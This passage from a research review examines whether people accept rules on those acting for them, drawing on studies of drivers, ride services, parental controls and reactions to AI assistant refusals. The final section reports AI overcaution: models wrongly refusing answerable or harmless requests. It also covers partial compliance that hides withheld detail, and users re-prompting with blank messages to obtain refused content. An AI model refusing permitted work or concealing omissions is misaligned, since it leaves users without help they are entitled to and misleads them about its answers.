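The charity evaluator GiveWell doubts that such a small change in speed could prevent a quarter of accidents. In its review, *Georgetown University Initiative on Innovation, Development, and Evaluation* (2018), it also points out that the matatus with stickers had had more accidents than the others before the second trial began. If that was bad luck, their accident rate would probably have fallen anyway. GiveWell still thinks there is reasonably strong evidence that the stickers work, but expects the true effect to be smaller than either trial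 found.

The stickers also asked passengers to object to danger, not to rule-breaking. A passenger who shouts at a driver for overtaking on a blind bend may be happy to ride at 90 km/h on an empty road.

### Choosing a safer bus

Passengers who dislike reckless driving could pick a safer bus instead of arguing, if they knew which one it was. For *Information and Competition in Lemon Markets*, Kelley, Lane and Schonholzer (2022) put trackers in 60 buses from five companies at a busy Nairobi station. They then stopped more than 2,500 passengers entering the station and gave some of them a pamphlet naming the company with the best safety record that month. The others got a pamphlet about safe driving in general.

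Passengers who learned which bus company was safest did not switch to it, although a small subsidy was enough to make people switch. They had no strong attachment to another company, so this result alone suggests that they cared little about the difference in safety. Halfway through the experiment, however, the researchers put up large signs saying that they were tracking the buses. After that, passengers who received the safety information chose the safer company, and some companies began to drive more safely.

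Passengers may not have believed a pamphlet from a stranger until the signs backed it up, or the signs may have changed what passengers expected the companies to do. The researchers randomly assigned the pamphlets but not the timing of the signs, so another change at the station could also have contributed.

Owners respond more clearly. In *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024), a random selection of Kenyan minibus owners got access to tracking data through an app. Once they could see what their drivers were doing, they changed the drivers' contracts to get more effort and less risk-taking, and their profits rose. They had a selfish reason to restrain their drivers, since owners pay for repairs, and nothing in the study suggests that they cared about the speed limit except as a way to protect the bus.

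An owner may want a careful driver and still employ him on terms that reward haste. In Addis Ababa, the driver typically pays the owner a fixed sum each day and keeps the rest of his earnings, according to *The Effect of Incentive Structures on Driver Behavior and Urban Road Safety* (Adego, Demeke and colleagues, 2026). An instruction to obey the speed limit would therefore reduce the driver's income but not the owner's.

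Paying drivers to be careful has had limited success. Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley tested an incentive scheme on 203 Kenyan minibuses in *Safer Driving for a Price* (2026). Drivers sped 29% less, but the improvement faded quickly. Adego and colleagues offered drivers a weekly bonus of 1,000 birr, minus 100 for each incident of speeding or sudden braking, but this had no clear effect. Drivers whose records the researchers posted in a group chat may have had one or two fewer incidents a week. The pilot had only 50 drivers, and the researchers did not assign all of them at random, so it could easily have missed a real difference or found a false one.

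### What Uber riders reward

Uber riders can rate their driver after every trip, so their ratings are better evidence of what passengers like. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) analysed 7.8 million trips on UberX, the company's main service, in Chicago in early 2017. Drivers' phones recorded speed, acceleration, braking and whether the driver was handling the phone. Riders rated about 30% of the trips, on a scale of one to five stars.

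Athey and colleagues compared trips by the same driver and adjusted for where and when each trip took place. A simpler comparison would mislead, because a trip may be slow because of traffic, and a rude driver may also be a fast one. The table shows the change in rating associated with a typical (one standard deviation) increase in each measure.

| What increased | Change in rating, in stars |
|---|---|
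| Trip time, relative to Uber's estimate | −0.023 |
| Distance, relative to Uber's estimate | −0.011 |
| Speed on the fastest stretches | −0.006 |
| Handling the phone | −0.006 |
| Hard acceleration | −0.004 |
| Hard braking | −0.004 |
| Speed on the slowest stretches | +0.004 |

The effects are tiny, partly because most trips get five stars whatever happens, so their relative sizes are more informative. Riders marked drivers down for going fast, but a typical delay lowered a driver's rating nearly four times as much as a typical increase in top speed.

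The researchers compared each car's speed with that of other UberX cars on the same block. On a typical trip, the fastest stretches were at about the 85th percentile, where the car was going faster than 85% of the others. Riders were happiest when those stretches were at about the 60th percentile. They also liked the slowest stretches to be slightly faster than usual. So riders wanted their driver to slow down on the fastest stretches, much as people in the simulator studies preferred a gentler style than their own.

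This does not mean they wanted him to keep to the speed limit. If most drivers on a road exceed the limit, a car at the 60th percentile is exceeding it too. The measure compares drivers with one another, so it doesn't show whether they obey the law.

Riders' tastes also changed with the time of day. In the morning rush, they no longer gave lower ratings for high top speeds, and keeping up speed on slow stretches raised their ratings more. Athey and colleagues think these riders were trying to get to work on time. UberX drivers seem to have responded to the change. They generally drove more slowly than drivers of ordinary taxis booked through the same app, but at rush hour the difference in top speed shrank by about two-fifths, and in the morning most of the difference in hard braking disappeared.

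This is the best evidence that riders press drivers to hurry, but it is indirect because nobody recorded whether riders said anything. Drivers might have sped up to fit in more trips while demand was high, though taxi drivers had a similar reason to hurry. Athey and colleagues also found that the same rider's trips resembled one another even with different drivers, which suggests that drivers adjust to the rider.

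Uber warns drivers whose average rating falls too low and eventually stops giving them trips. After a single warning, drivers handled their phones less, held a steadier speed and took more efficient routes, according to Savchuk's *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (2025), an account of a later version of the study. In a randomised experiment, drivers who could see a detailed record of their own driving also improved, especially the worst tenth. The later version found that UberX and taxi drivers gave about equally good rides, whereas the 2019 draft had concluded that UberX drivers gave better ones.

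A rating system like this enforces riders' preferences, which only partly overlap with the law. It punishes a driver who brakes hard or plays with his phone, but it may also punish one who keeps to a 30 mph limit when his rider is late for work. Uber knows how fast each car is going, so it could enforce the speed limit directly, but its practice seems to vary. *Globalization, platform work, and wellbeing* compares Uber drivers in London, Helsinki and St Petersburg, and reports that a focus on speeding was most prominent in St Petersburg. One London driver said the company had never punished him for speeding and that monitoring speed through an app made no sense.

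### A taxi that keeps to the limit

An Uber driver may hurry if a rider asks, but passengers in Waymo's driverless taxis have no driver to ask. Waymo, which operates in several American cities, has a policy of following posted speed limits with narrow exceptions. Some of the robotaxi users Deng and He interviewed liked this kind of caution.

People have also paid more for it. The price-comparison app Obi found that in spring 2025 a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Around the end of that year, the averages were $19.69, $17.47 and $15.47. Waymo gave more than 14 million rides in 2025.

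Ridership does not show that riders like the speed limit, because they also get a car to themselves, no conversation, no tip and, for some, the novelty of an empty driver's seat. A rider might enjoy all of that and still wish the car would go faster, but Waymo doesn't sell a faster version for them to choose. Obi's figures are the prices that companies quoted, which can be high because there are too few cars to meet demand.

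Obeying the speed limit may add so little time to a trip that riders hardly notice. A five-mile stretch of freeway takes 4 minutes at 75 mph and about 4 minutes 37 seconds at 65. On city streets, traffic lights and queues usually affect travel time more than the speed limit does. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025, so most of the rides it had sold by then were on roads where a human driver could have saved little time by speeding.

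The choices of riders who are running late would be more informative. If regular Waymo customers switch to a human driver when they have a flight to catch, even when the two services cost the same and can pick them up equally soon, they are avoiding something about how the Waymo drives or the route it takes. If they stick with Waymo, they probably don't mind the limit much.

### A car that lets its owner choose

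Tesla, unlike Waymo, lets its customers choose how the car drives. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, accelerates and brakes while the owner watches the road from behind the wheel and takes over when necessary. The owner picks a speed profile. By October 2025 the profiles ran from "Sloth" through "Chill", "Standard" and "Hurry" to "Mad Max", which Tesla described as having higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than "Hurry".

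That month, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information about "Mad Max." It added that the human behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

None of the names includes a speed or refers to a law. A speed profile lets the owner ask the car to hurry without telling it to speed, much like the profit dial that led so many people to cheat in the die-roll experiments. The comparison is imperfect, since a Tesla owner can see the speed on the screen and is supposed to be watching. But an owner who would feel uneasy about typing "80" on a 65 mph road might select "Hurry" without hesitating.

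The fact that Tesla offers "Mad Max" does not show how many owners want it. Some may try it once to film the result and then go back to "Standard". Others may choose "Hurry" only because "Standard" is slower than the surrounding traffic. To measure demand for speeding, Tesla would have to report how many miles owners drive in each profile and how often the car exceeds the speed limit in each. Even then, the mileage for the default profile would overstate how many owners prefer it, because some would never change the setting.

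### Why a hired ride and an owned car might differ

A Tesla owner gets the speeding ticket and a Waymo passenger does not, so fear of a fine should make the owner more cautious. Legal liability therefore doesn't explain why an owner would want to go faster, but it better explains what the companies are willing to offer. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to ticket. From July 2026, a state law lets officers report such violations to the company. With no driver to blame, Waymo has good reason to avoid a "Mad Max" setting. Tesla can offer one more easily because the owner bears the responsibility.

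How the customer feels depends more on whether he can override the car. A Tesla owner can correct the car's speed at any moment, as drivers often did in the simulator test of a law-abiding car. A Waymo passenger can't, so reactance theory predicts that he will mind the limit less. He can also read or sleep, while the Tesla owner has to watch the road and notices how slowly the car is going.

Waymo riders may also seem more tolerant of cautious driving than Tesla owners just because the impatient riders have left. Someone who can't stand a cautious car can order an Uber next time, so the remaining Waymo riders are probably those who mind its caution least. A Tesla owner has already bought the car, so if the software drives too slowly for him, he will change the setting or turn it off rather than switch cars.

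Other drivers honk and glare at the person behind the wheel of a slow car, even if software is doing the driving. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi can feel that this has nothing to do with her, but the company can't dismiss it that way. In late 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had made its cars more assertive because overly passive ones were disrupting traffic. People who had never booked a Waymo may therefore have done as much to change how it drives as its paying passengers.

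## Are people readier to limit others than themselves?

People support a limit somewhat more when they are thinking of others, but in the most careful experiment they mostly imposed rules they already followed themselves. Most American parents set screen rules for their children, and about two-thirds say they spend too much time on their own phones. People also limit themselves. When students on one course could choose their own deadlines, most set them earlier than they had to.

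This matters because a delegate is also another party. A man who wants a speed cap on his taxi may want one on every taxi, including those he never rides in. The car drivers who asked for limits on trucks weren't thinking of anyone who worked for them, and neither were the people who wanted others to buy self-sacrificing cars. The acceptance gap therefore has two parts:

acceptance gap = (acceptance for a delegate − acceptance for a stranger) + (acceptance for a stranger − acceptance for oneself)

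In the earlier example of 100 invented speeders, 30 would accept a cap of 65 on their own car and 80 would accept the same cap on a taxi they ride in. If 75 would also accept it on a taxi carrying somebody else, a general readiness to limit others would explain 45 points of the 50-point gap, and delegation only 5. The American survey on speed limiters came closest to measuring views on limiting a taxi that carries somebody else, and its respondents saw only slightly more value in limiting taxi drivers than in limiting themselves.

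### The third-person effect

*The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, a 1983 paper by the sociologist W. Phillips Davison, offers one reason why people might favour limits on others. Under the third-person effect, people who see an advertisement or a piece of propaganda expect it to influence others more than themselves. They may act on that expectation even if the message persuades nobody. One of Davison's examples came from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, when Japanese planes dropped leaflets urging black American troops not to risk their lives for white men. Commanders withdrew the troops the next day, although Davison had no evidence that the leaflets had swayed any of them.

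Almost 90% of respondents in two Midwestern cities thought the mass media influenced other people more than themselves, according to *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* (1991). Many of them must have been wrong, unless a few very gullible people account for most of the media's influence. Davison, as quoted by the blogger Adrian Monck, wondered whether people judge the effect on others fairly well but underestimate the effect on themselves. If so, a driver who thinks other people need a speed limiter may be right, but may underestimate his own need for one.

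Believing that others are easily led does not by itself make someone want to restrict them. *Behind the third-person effect* (2001) found that the best predictor of support for censorship was paternalism, the belief that other people need protection for their own good.

### Policies for "you" and policies for "people"

Cornwell and Krantz (2014), in *Public policy for thee, but not for me*, tested whether the third-person effect extends to public policy. American volunteers rated their support for government proposals from 1 to 7. Some read a justification about themselves, such as "when you need to pay more for gasoline, you will drive less", while others read the same sentence about "people".

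In Study 1, 85 participants rated four policies, and support averaged about 0.6 points higher with the "people" wording. In Study 2, 296 participants each rated eight of sixteen policies, and the difference was about 0.4 points. Both differences were statistically significant. The table gives the average support for the four policies used in both studies.

| Policy | Study 1, "people" | Study 1, "you" | Study 2, "people" | Study 2, "you" |
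|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise fuel prices to cut emissions | 2.97 | 2.30 | 3.07 | 2.25 |
| Raise fines for petty crime | 4.19 | 4.09 | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| Give tax breaks for volunteering | 5.50 | 5.19 | 5.32 | 4.95 |
| Tax income more if people don't save it for retirement | 3.40 | 2.16 | 2.78 | 3.05 |

The wording barely changed support for fines. For the savings tax, it produced the largest difference in Study 1 and a small one in the opposite direction in Study 2, so the result for any single policy is unreliable. In Study 2, twelve of the sixteen policies got more support with the "people" wording. One of the four exceptions was immediate licence suspension for using a phone at the wheel, the proposal most like a speed limit. It averaged 4.56 with "people" and 4.57 with "you".

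Participants who read about "people" thought the policies were more likely to work. Once Cornwell and Krantz adjusted for that belief, the wording no longer made a significant difference. This explanation fits taxes and nudges, which work only if people respond to them. It fits a speed governor less well, because the governor limits every driver to 65, regardless of willpower.

Some participants in Study 2 read no justification, and they supported the policies about as much as those who read one about "you". They too said they had thought mainly about people in general, so thinking about others was not enough to raise support. Participants also had to read a reason why the policy would work on others. The same reason did not raise support when it was about themselves.

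Both versions described a policy that would apply to everyone, including the reader. The studies therefore show how people respond when a proposal makes them think of others. This is weaker evidence than a direct choice between limiting others and limiting oneself.

### Removing a stranger's options

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism*, gave people real power over strangers. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants acted as "choice architects". Each saw three payments that a later participant, the chooser, might receive, and decided which of them to leave available. One set of options was:

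- €15 in six months
- €2 that day and €12 in six months
- €4 that day and €2 in six months

A chooser who took the last option would give up €9 in total to get €4 at once. The architects gained nothing by removing it. They could express an opinion without removing an option, by marking it as a bad idea or writing the chooser a message. Choosers ranked all three options before learning which were available, so removing one could not spare them temptation.

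Architects removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% and the most patient one 5%. About 38% of architects never removed anything in the main rounds. In rounds where architects removed something, they said 65% of the time that this was better for the chooser and 26% of the time that it was worse.

Ambuehl and colleagues compared two explanations for why an architect might remove the tempting option. She might be projecting her own *mistakes*, meaning that she struggles to save and expects others to struggle too. Or she might be projecting her own *ideals*, meaning that she saves easily and thinks others share her values, or ought to. Impatient architects should be the strictest under the first explanation, and patient ones under the second.

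The patient participants were readier to limit others than themselves. Among architects who ever removed an option from choosers, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did, out of a possible difference of €5. Views on taxes showed the same pattern. The researchers asked these residents of Germany about Swiss taxes, which they would not have to pay. Smokers were less likely to favour a tobacco tax, and frequent binge drinkers were less likely to favour an alcohol tax.

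The strictest architects were imposing limits that would hardly have affected them, so this does not look like hypocrisy. By the same logic, the less someone speeds, the keener they would be to cap a stranger's speed. A general readiness to limit others may therefore explain little of the acceptance gap among people who break the rule themselves, and they are the ones whose tolerance is in doubt. But the experiment did not offer architects a limit on their own choices, and a patient saver might remove the €4 option for a stranger yet resent anyone who removed it for her.

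Architects did pay attention to what choosers wanted. They were more lenient towards people who described themselves as impatient and happy about it than towards those who often regretted their impatience. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) reports a later experiment in which architects who knew what someone preferred gave that preference and their own about equal weight. They were also more likely to impose an option if it carried no risk, so some of what looks like projecting their own ideals may be a wish to keep other people safe.

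Among architects who removed options, 29.5% of the most patient quarter also underestimated how many choosers their limits would affect, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter. They had assumed that others would choose much as they did. An AI developer's staff could make the same mistake about a rule that forbids something they never want to do.

### Rules for children

Parental controls can show how readily people limit someone else and how much trouble they will take to do it, but not whether people would accept limits on someone acting for them. A mother who blocks a video app hasn't asked her son to do anything for her, she loses nothing when he can't watch, and she is acting mainly for his good. She might still object to a taxi driver who keeps to 65 when she is late.

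Support for limiting what children do online is high. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 American adults, six in ten favoured banning under-16s from social media and one in five opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans support under-16 social media ban, poll shows*. *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* (McClain, Sidoti and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew's survey of 3,054 parents with a child aged 12 or under. In that survey, 67% wanted technology companies to do more to set rules for children online, and 55% wanted lawmakers to do more.

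A 2023 Pew survey, which McClain and colleagues cite, found that 81% of adults but only 46% of teenagers supported requiring minors to get a parent's consent to use social media.

Fewer parents use the tools they already have. In early 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,000 children aged 10 to 17 and 1,000 of their parents. *Connected and Protected* (2025), the institute's report, shows that only about half of the parents used formal parental controls. Fortune (2025) gives the figures as 47% for smartphones, 43% for laptops and 35% for game consoles. The institute's chief executive told the magazine that many parents had admitted asking their children for help setting up the controls.

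Even these figures may be too high, because they rely on what parents report. In January 2024 the head of Snap told the US Senate that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the country and that about 200,000 parents used its supervision tools, or about one parent for every hundred teenagers. Some of the other parents may have limited the whole phone instead, but the gap between the survey answers and the company's count is very large.

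Parents also find it hard to enforce limits consistently. In Pew's survey, 86% had rules about when, where or how their child could use screens, but only 19% of parents said they stuck to their rules all the time, and another 55% said most of the time. Enforcing rules in person takes daily effort, which may be one reason so many parents want companies and lawmakers to do it for them.

Of the same parents, 65% said they spent too much time on their smartphone and 47% said they spent too much on social media. These figures don't show how many had limited their own use. In separate focus groups, one parent described switching her phone to airplane mode while the children did their homework. Another felt it would be "hypocritical of me having social media but then my kids can't". To measure whether parents limit their children more readily than themselves, Pew would have to ask each parent whether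 they set a daily cap on the child's phone and on their own.

There is less evidence on how children respond. One parent in the focus groups said that "when you restrict a kid from something, they want it more", which is what reactance theory predicts. However, parents in the institute's survey who used controls reported less screen time for their children, according to Fortune. The controls may have reduced it, or parents who watch their children closely may both install controls and limit screen time in other ways.

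### Controls on a child's chatbot

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours or turn off features such as voice mode. The company also said it would alert parents if it detected signs that the teenager might self-harm. The teenager has to agree to the link and can later end it, but OpenAI notifies the parent if they do. In August 2026 the company announced a separate version for users aged 13 to 17, with parental controls and a study mode (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI builds dedicated ChatGPT experience for teens with parental controls*).

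These controls are closer to a limit on a delegate than a block on a video app is, but the AI acts for the teenager, while the parent sets the limit. For example, a boy may want ChatGPT to write his essay but find that his mother has left it in a mode that guides him through the work instead. Researchers could compare his reaction to this limit with his reaction to a school rule against copying an essay himself.

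A survey by Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, found that parents and children aged 12 to 17 agreed on the need for safeguards on AI, although the children were more optimistic about the technology. But a teenager who supports safeguards on chatbots in principle may still refuse to link his account.

Some parents don't know that their child uses a chatbot, so they have no reason to look for its controls. FOSI (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 American and Australian families and found that 27% of parents thought their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of children said they had.

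Parents who turn on the controls may get less than they expect. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputed the findings. If the findings are right, even an exact count of families who keep the alerts on would reveal little about whether they accept them, because most would never have received one.

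### Limits people set for themselves

People sometimes choose to restrict themselves. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, let 51 professionals on a course at MIT set their own binding deadlines for three short papers. A paper lost 1% of its grade for each day it was late. Handing in a paper early brought no extra feedback, so students who wanted only flexibility should have set all three deadlines for the last day of the course, since they could still finish sooner. Only about a quarter of the students did this.

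The students limited themselves, but perhaps too loosely. Another class, with evenly spaced deadlines set by the teacher, got somewhat better grades, averaging about 89 compared with 86. Ariely and Wertenbroch did not randomly assign students to the two classes, but did randomly assign people in a later proofreading experiment. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own found fewer, and those with a single final deadline found the fewest.

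People sometimes choose a limit they don't want. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) let gym members choose between receiving a sum of money unconditionally and receiving it only if they went to the gym often. Many chose the condition, as people who want to bind themselves would. But a good number also accepted a version that paid only if they went rarely. People who took one were more likely to take the other, which suggests that some of them were accepting whatever the researchers offered.

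In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them an app that let them cap their own daily use of other apps. Over twelve weeks, those users spent 22 minutes a day less on social media and similar apps than participants without the app, a fall of about 16%. Some could lift a cap as soon as they reached it, some had to wait up to twenty minutes, and some could not lift it that day.

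So people will use limits on themselves, and on average these limits change what they do, even when many of them have a way out. But individual users may respond very differently. One may stop when her time is up, while another lifts the cap every evening but never deletes it, and a count of active caps would include both. Apple's built-in limits are especially easy to lift, because a user who runs out of time can tap a button to ignore the limit for the rest of the day. A user who wants a firmer limit can ask a friend to choose the passcode and keep it secret.

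## How do people react when an AI assistant refuses?

Users dislike refusals from AI assistants, especially refusals on ethical grounds. When visitors to a website compared two models' replies to the same request, they preferred an ordinary answer 36% of the time, a refusal for lack of ability 16% of the time and a refusal on ethical grounds 8% of the time. In another experiment, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Yet people also tend to favour safeguards on AI in general, so they can want rules for everyone's assistant and still resent a refusal of their own request.

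Unlike people who cap their own screen time, users of an AI assistant often discover its limits only when it refuses. Reactance theory predicts more resentment when people discover limits this way. Almost none of the research measures how people would feel about the same rule if they were acting for themselves, so most of it provides only one of the two numbers needed to calculate the acceptance gap.

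### Three reasons to refuse

An assistant may refuse a request because it lacks the knowledge or tools, because its developer trained it to decline requests of that kind, or by mistake. For example, an assistant with no access to market data can't give today's gold price. An assistant may be able to explain how to break into a computer but decline to do so. It may also wrongly refuse to tell a camper how to light a fire without matches because it was trained not to help arsonists. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a paper on how AI models learn to refuse, names the first two reasons in its title.

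An assistant can wrongly refuse by claiming not to know something it does know. In one test, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 57% of the factual questions it could have answered. An assistant can also refuse by applying an ethical rule where the rule makes no sense. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a paper that classifies refusals, describes work by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which a model declines to help someone get around a rule even if the rule is unjust or absurd.

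Users often can't tell why an assistant has refused, because "I can't help with that" doesn't give a reason. Someone who mistakes a missing tool for a moral objection may be angrier than the facts warrant.

### A false answer or no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals for lack of knowledge. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. A reply to each question appeared on the screen as if an AI were typing it. Each reply was either true, false or a refusal.

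The researchers divided participants into five groups. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw 2, and two groups saw 4. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false. In one group of each pair, the assistant said only that it could not answer. In the other, it added that it had found too little information or that its information conflicted.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false answers, and least satisfied with refusals. The table gives the average satisfaction with refusals.

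| Refusals among 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. Perhaps people start to hear the reasons as excuses rather than caution after several refusals.

Participants rated true answers at about 3.9 out of 5 for accuracy and false ones at about 3.1, so when they preferred a false answer, they had some doubts about it but thought it might well be right. A wrong answer also had no consequences for them, since nobody had to take the medicine or file the tax return. Finally, participants rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer", which a refusal doesn't contain, so the wording of the question may explain some of the low satisfaction score for refusals.

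Participants rated the assistant's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did, though a human adviser who admits ignorance might earn more trust when she does give an answer. They saw each refusal as a sign that the assistant was unsure about that question, but not as evidence that it was choosing its other answers carefully.

People who scored high on a questionnaire about wanting definite answers rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the assistants that refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. The users who most want an assistant to answer everything may therefore be the most easily misled by its mistakes. Nahar and colleagues warn that training AI models on users' ratings may teach the models to guess, because users prefer a plausible guess to an admission of doubt.

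An assistant that declines to guess is following a kind of rule, since it could have made up an answer. But this rule doesn't stop the user from doing anything she wanted to do or imply that she was wrong to ask, so the results may not carry over to refusals on ethical grounds.

### The penalty for ethical refusals

Users rate ethical refusals even lower than technical ones. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two AI models' replies to their request and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a program to classify the rest. The program matched the hand labels on 88% of replies it had not seen.

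| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caution | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%. After Pasch adjusted for the models and reply length, an ethical refusal was 37 percentage points less likely to win than an ordinary answer, and a technical refusal was 21 points less likely.

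People mind ethical refusals more, even though both kinds leave them without help, possibly because they feel judged. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, found that chatbot refusals open with an apology but then tend to make the matter sound more serious. A user who wanted a rude birthday poem might well take offence at a short lecture on respect.

However, Pasch's figures suggest that visitors minded not getting help more than being lectured. After the same adjustments, an answer with an ethical caution was only 7 points less likely to win than one without, so people will apparently tolerate some moralising if they get what they asked for.

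The quality of the competing answer might also explain the difference. If one model responds that it can't provide today's gold price, a rival's price may be made up, and a careful visitor may notice. When the request is for a crude joke, a rival that doesn't refuse probably does provide one. Visitors could then prefer technical refusals because the competing answers were worse, even if they felt the same about both kinds of refusal.

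Many ethical refusals may also have been mistakes. A program that screens for harmful content did not flag 70% of the requests that received an ethical refusal. The unflagged requests included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged requests and 11% on flagged ones. On requests involving illegal activity or hate, they won 15% to 17% of the time.

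Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly harmful. This is plausible, but these win rates don't control for the other model's reply. Two models are more likely to both refuse a request for something illegal, and a refusal is more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer. Just over half of the comparisons involving illegal activity ended in a tie, as one would expect if both models had often refused. To separate the two explanations, Pasch would have to compare flagged and unflagged requests only where the other model answered.

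Chatbot Arena visitors may also judge refusals unusually harshly. Many come to test the models, and they often see one model's refusal next to another model's answer, while most people using an assistant at home see only one reply.

### What users do next

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what people did after a refusal instead of how they rated it. AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one user's request and grant it when another user asks. In one case, two people asked a model called Vicuna for a violent speech like those gangsters give their followers. The person Vicuna refused left, while the other got help and sent another message.

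Kireyev searched two public collections of conversations for many such near-identical requests, and compared how often people sent another message after a refusal with how often they did after an answer. Thirteen samples, each covering one model, were large enough to give a precise estimate. In 7 of them, refusals cut the share of people who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

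People were 3 percentage points less likely to continue after a model called Koala refused a request than after it answered, once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked. Without that adjustment, the gap was 21 points, which overstates the effect of refusals because people who make risky requests tend to leave early even when the model helps them.

Leaving is also an ambiguous sign, since people may leave in anger or because they accept the refusal and have nothing more to ask. Those who stay haven't necessarily accepted it either. In a sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the messages that people wrote after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. Many other users sent a blank message, which made the model try again and often produce what it had just refused. They had found a way to override the refusal, as the motorway drivers did when they kept pressing the red button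 on their speed limiter.

With the same version of GPT-4o, further conversation fell 7.6 points per refusal among ordinary users, but 2.9 points in a sample with many more risky requests. Users who ask for risky things may expect some refusals and mind them less, or may be better at getting around them. The models in these samples are now old, and the users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, so the figures don't show how many customers a company would lose from a refusal today.

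### Does the wording help?

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested five ways of replying to a sensitive request: full compliance, flat refusal, refusal with an explanation, refusal with a suggestion of a safer topic, and partial compliance. In partial compliance, the assistant gave general information but left out details the user could act on, without mentioning the omission.

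The 480 participants, all in the United States, had eight exchanges each, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The researchers gave them a question and a motive for asking it. For example, a participant who asked how to recover deleted messages from a phone might be helping a relative recover treasured family messages, or trying to expose someone else's private conversations. The question was the same in both cases. Participants then rated the reply from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings implied by the researchers' analysis:

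| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with another topic | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Full compliance did best, followed by partial compliance, which raised frustration less than half as much as a flat refusal did. But people may have liked partial compliance because they didn't fully realise that the assistant was holding something back. They rated it as slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reasons, even though it was the only limited reply that concealed the limit. They did notice that it complied less than a full answer.

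The style of the reply mattered far more than the motive, explaining 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the reply, compared with less than 0.1% for the motive. That comparison understates the role of motive, because a harmful motive should make help seem less appropriate and a refusal more so, and the two effects cancel out in an average. When the reply suited the motive, by helping with a harmless purpose or refusing a harmful one, people rated it 0.38 points more appropriate. This effect is real but small compared with the 2.36-point difference between full compliance and a flat refusal.

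Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals, but their analysis can't show this. They try to separate the effects of the motive, the refusal and the match between them, but any two of these determine the third. Adding up the published coefficients gives each group's average rating, and for flat refusals the averages show the opposite. People with a harmful motive were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a flat refusal than people with a harmless motive, and rated it about 1.1 points more appropriate. They still disliked it, but they seem to have recognised that they had less reason to complain. A flat refusal of a harmless request, which is what a mistaken refusal looks like to the user, got the lowest ratings of any reply.

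Participants were only role-playing, and a person who really wants to read someone else's messages may be less fair-minded. The questions also all sounded innocent, such as how vaccines work and what a balanced diet does for you, and refusing to answer them looks absurd whatever the motive. People would probably be more forgiving if an assistant refused to write a threatening letter.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about technical limits and one about company policy. The sample was small, about 105 people according to Kireyev. Participants found brief refusals with no reason the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else. Zheng's participants, however, liked a change of topic no better than an explanation, possibly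 because the suggested topics were less useful to them.

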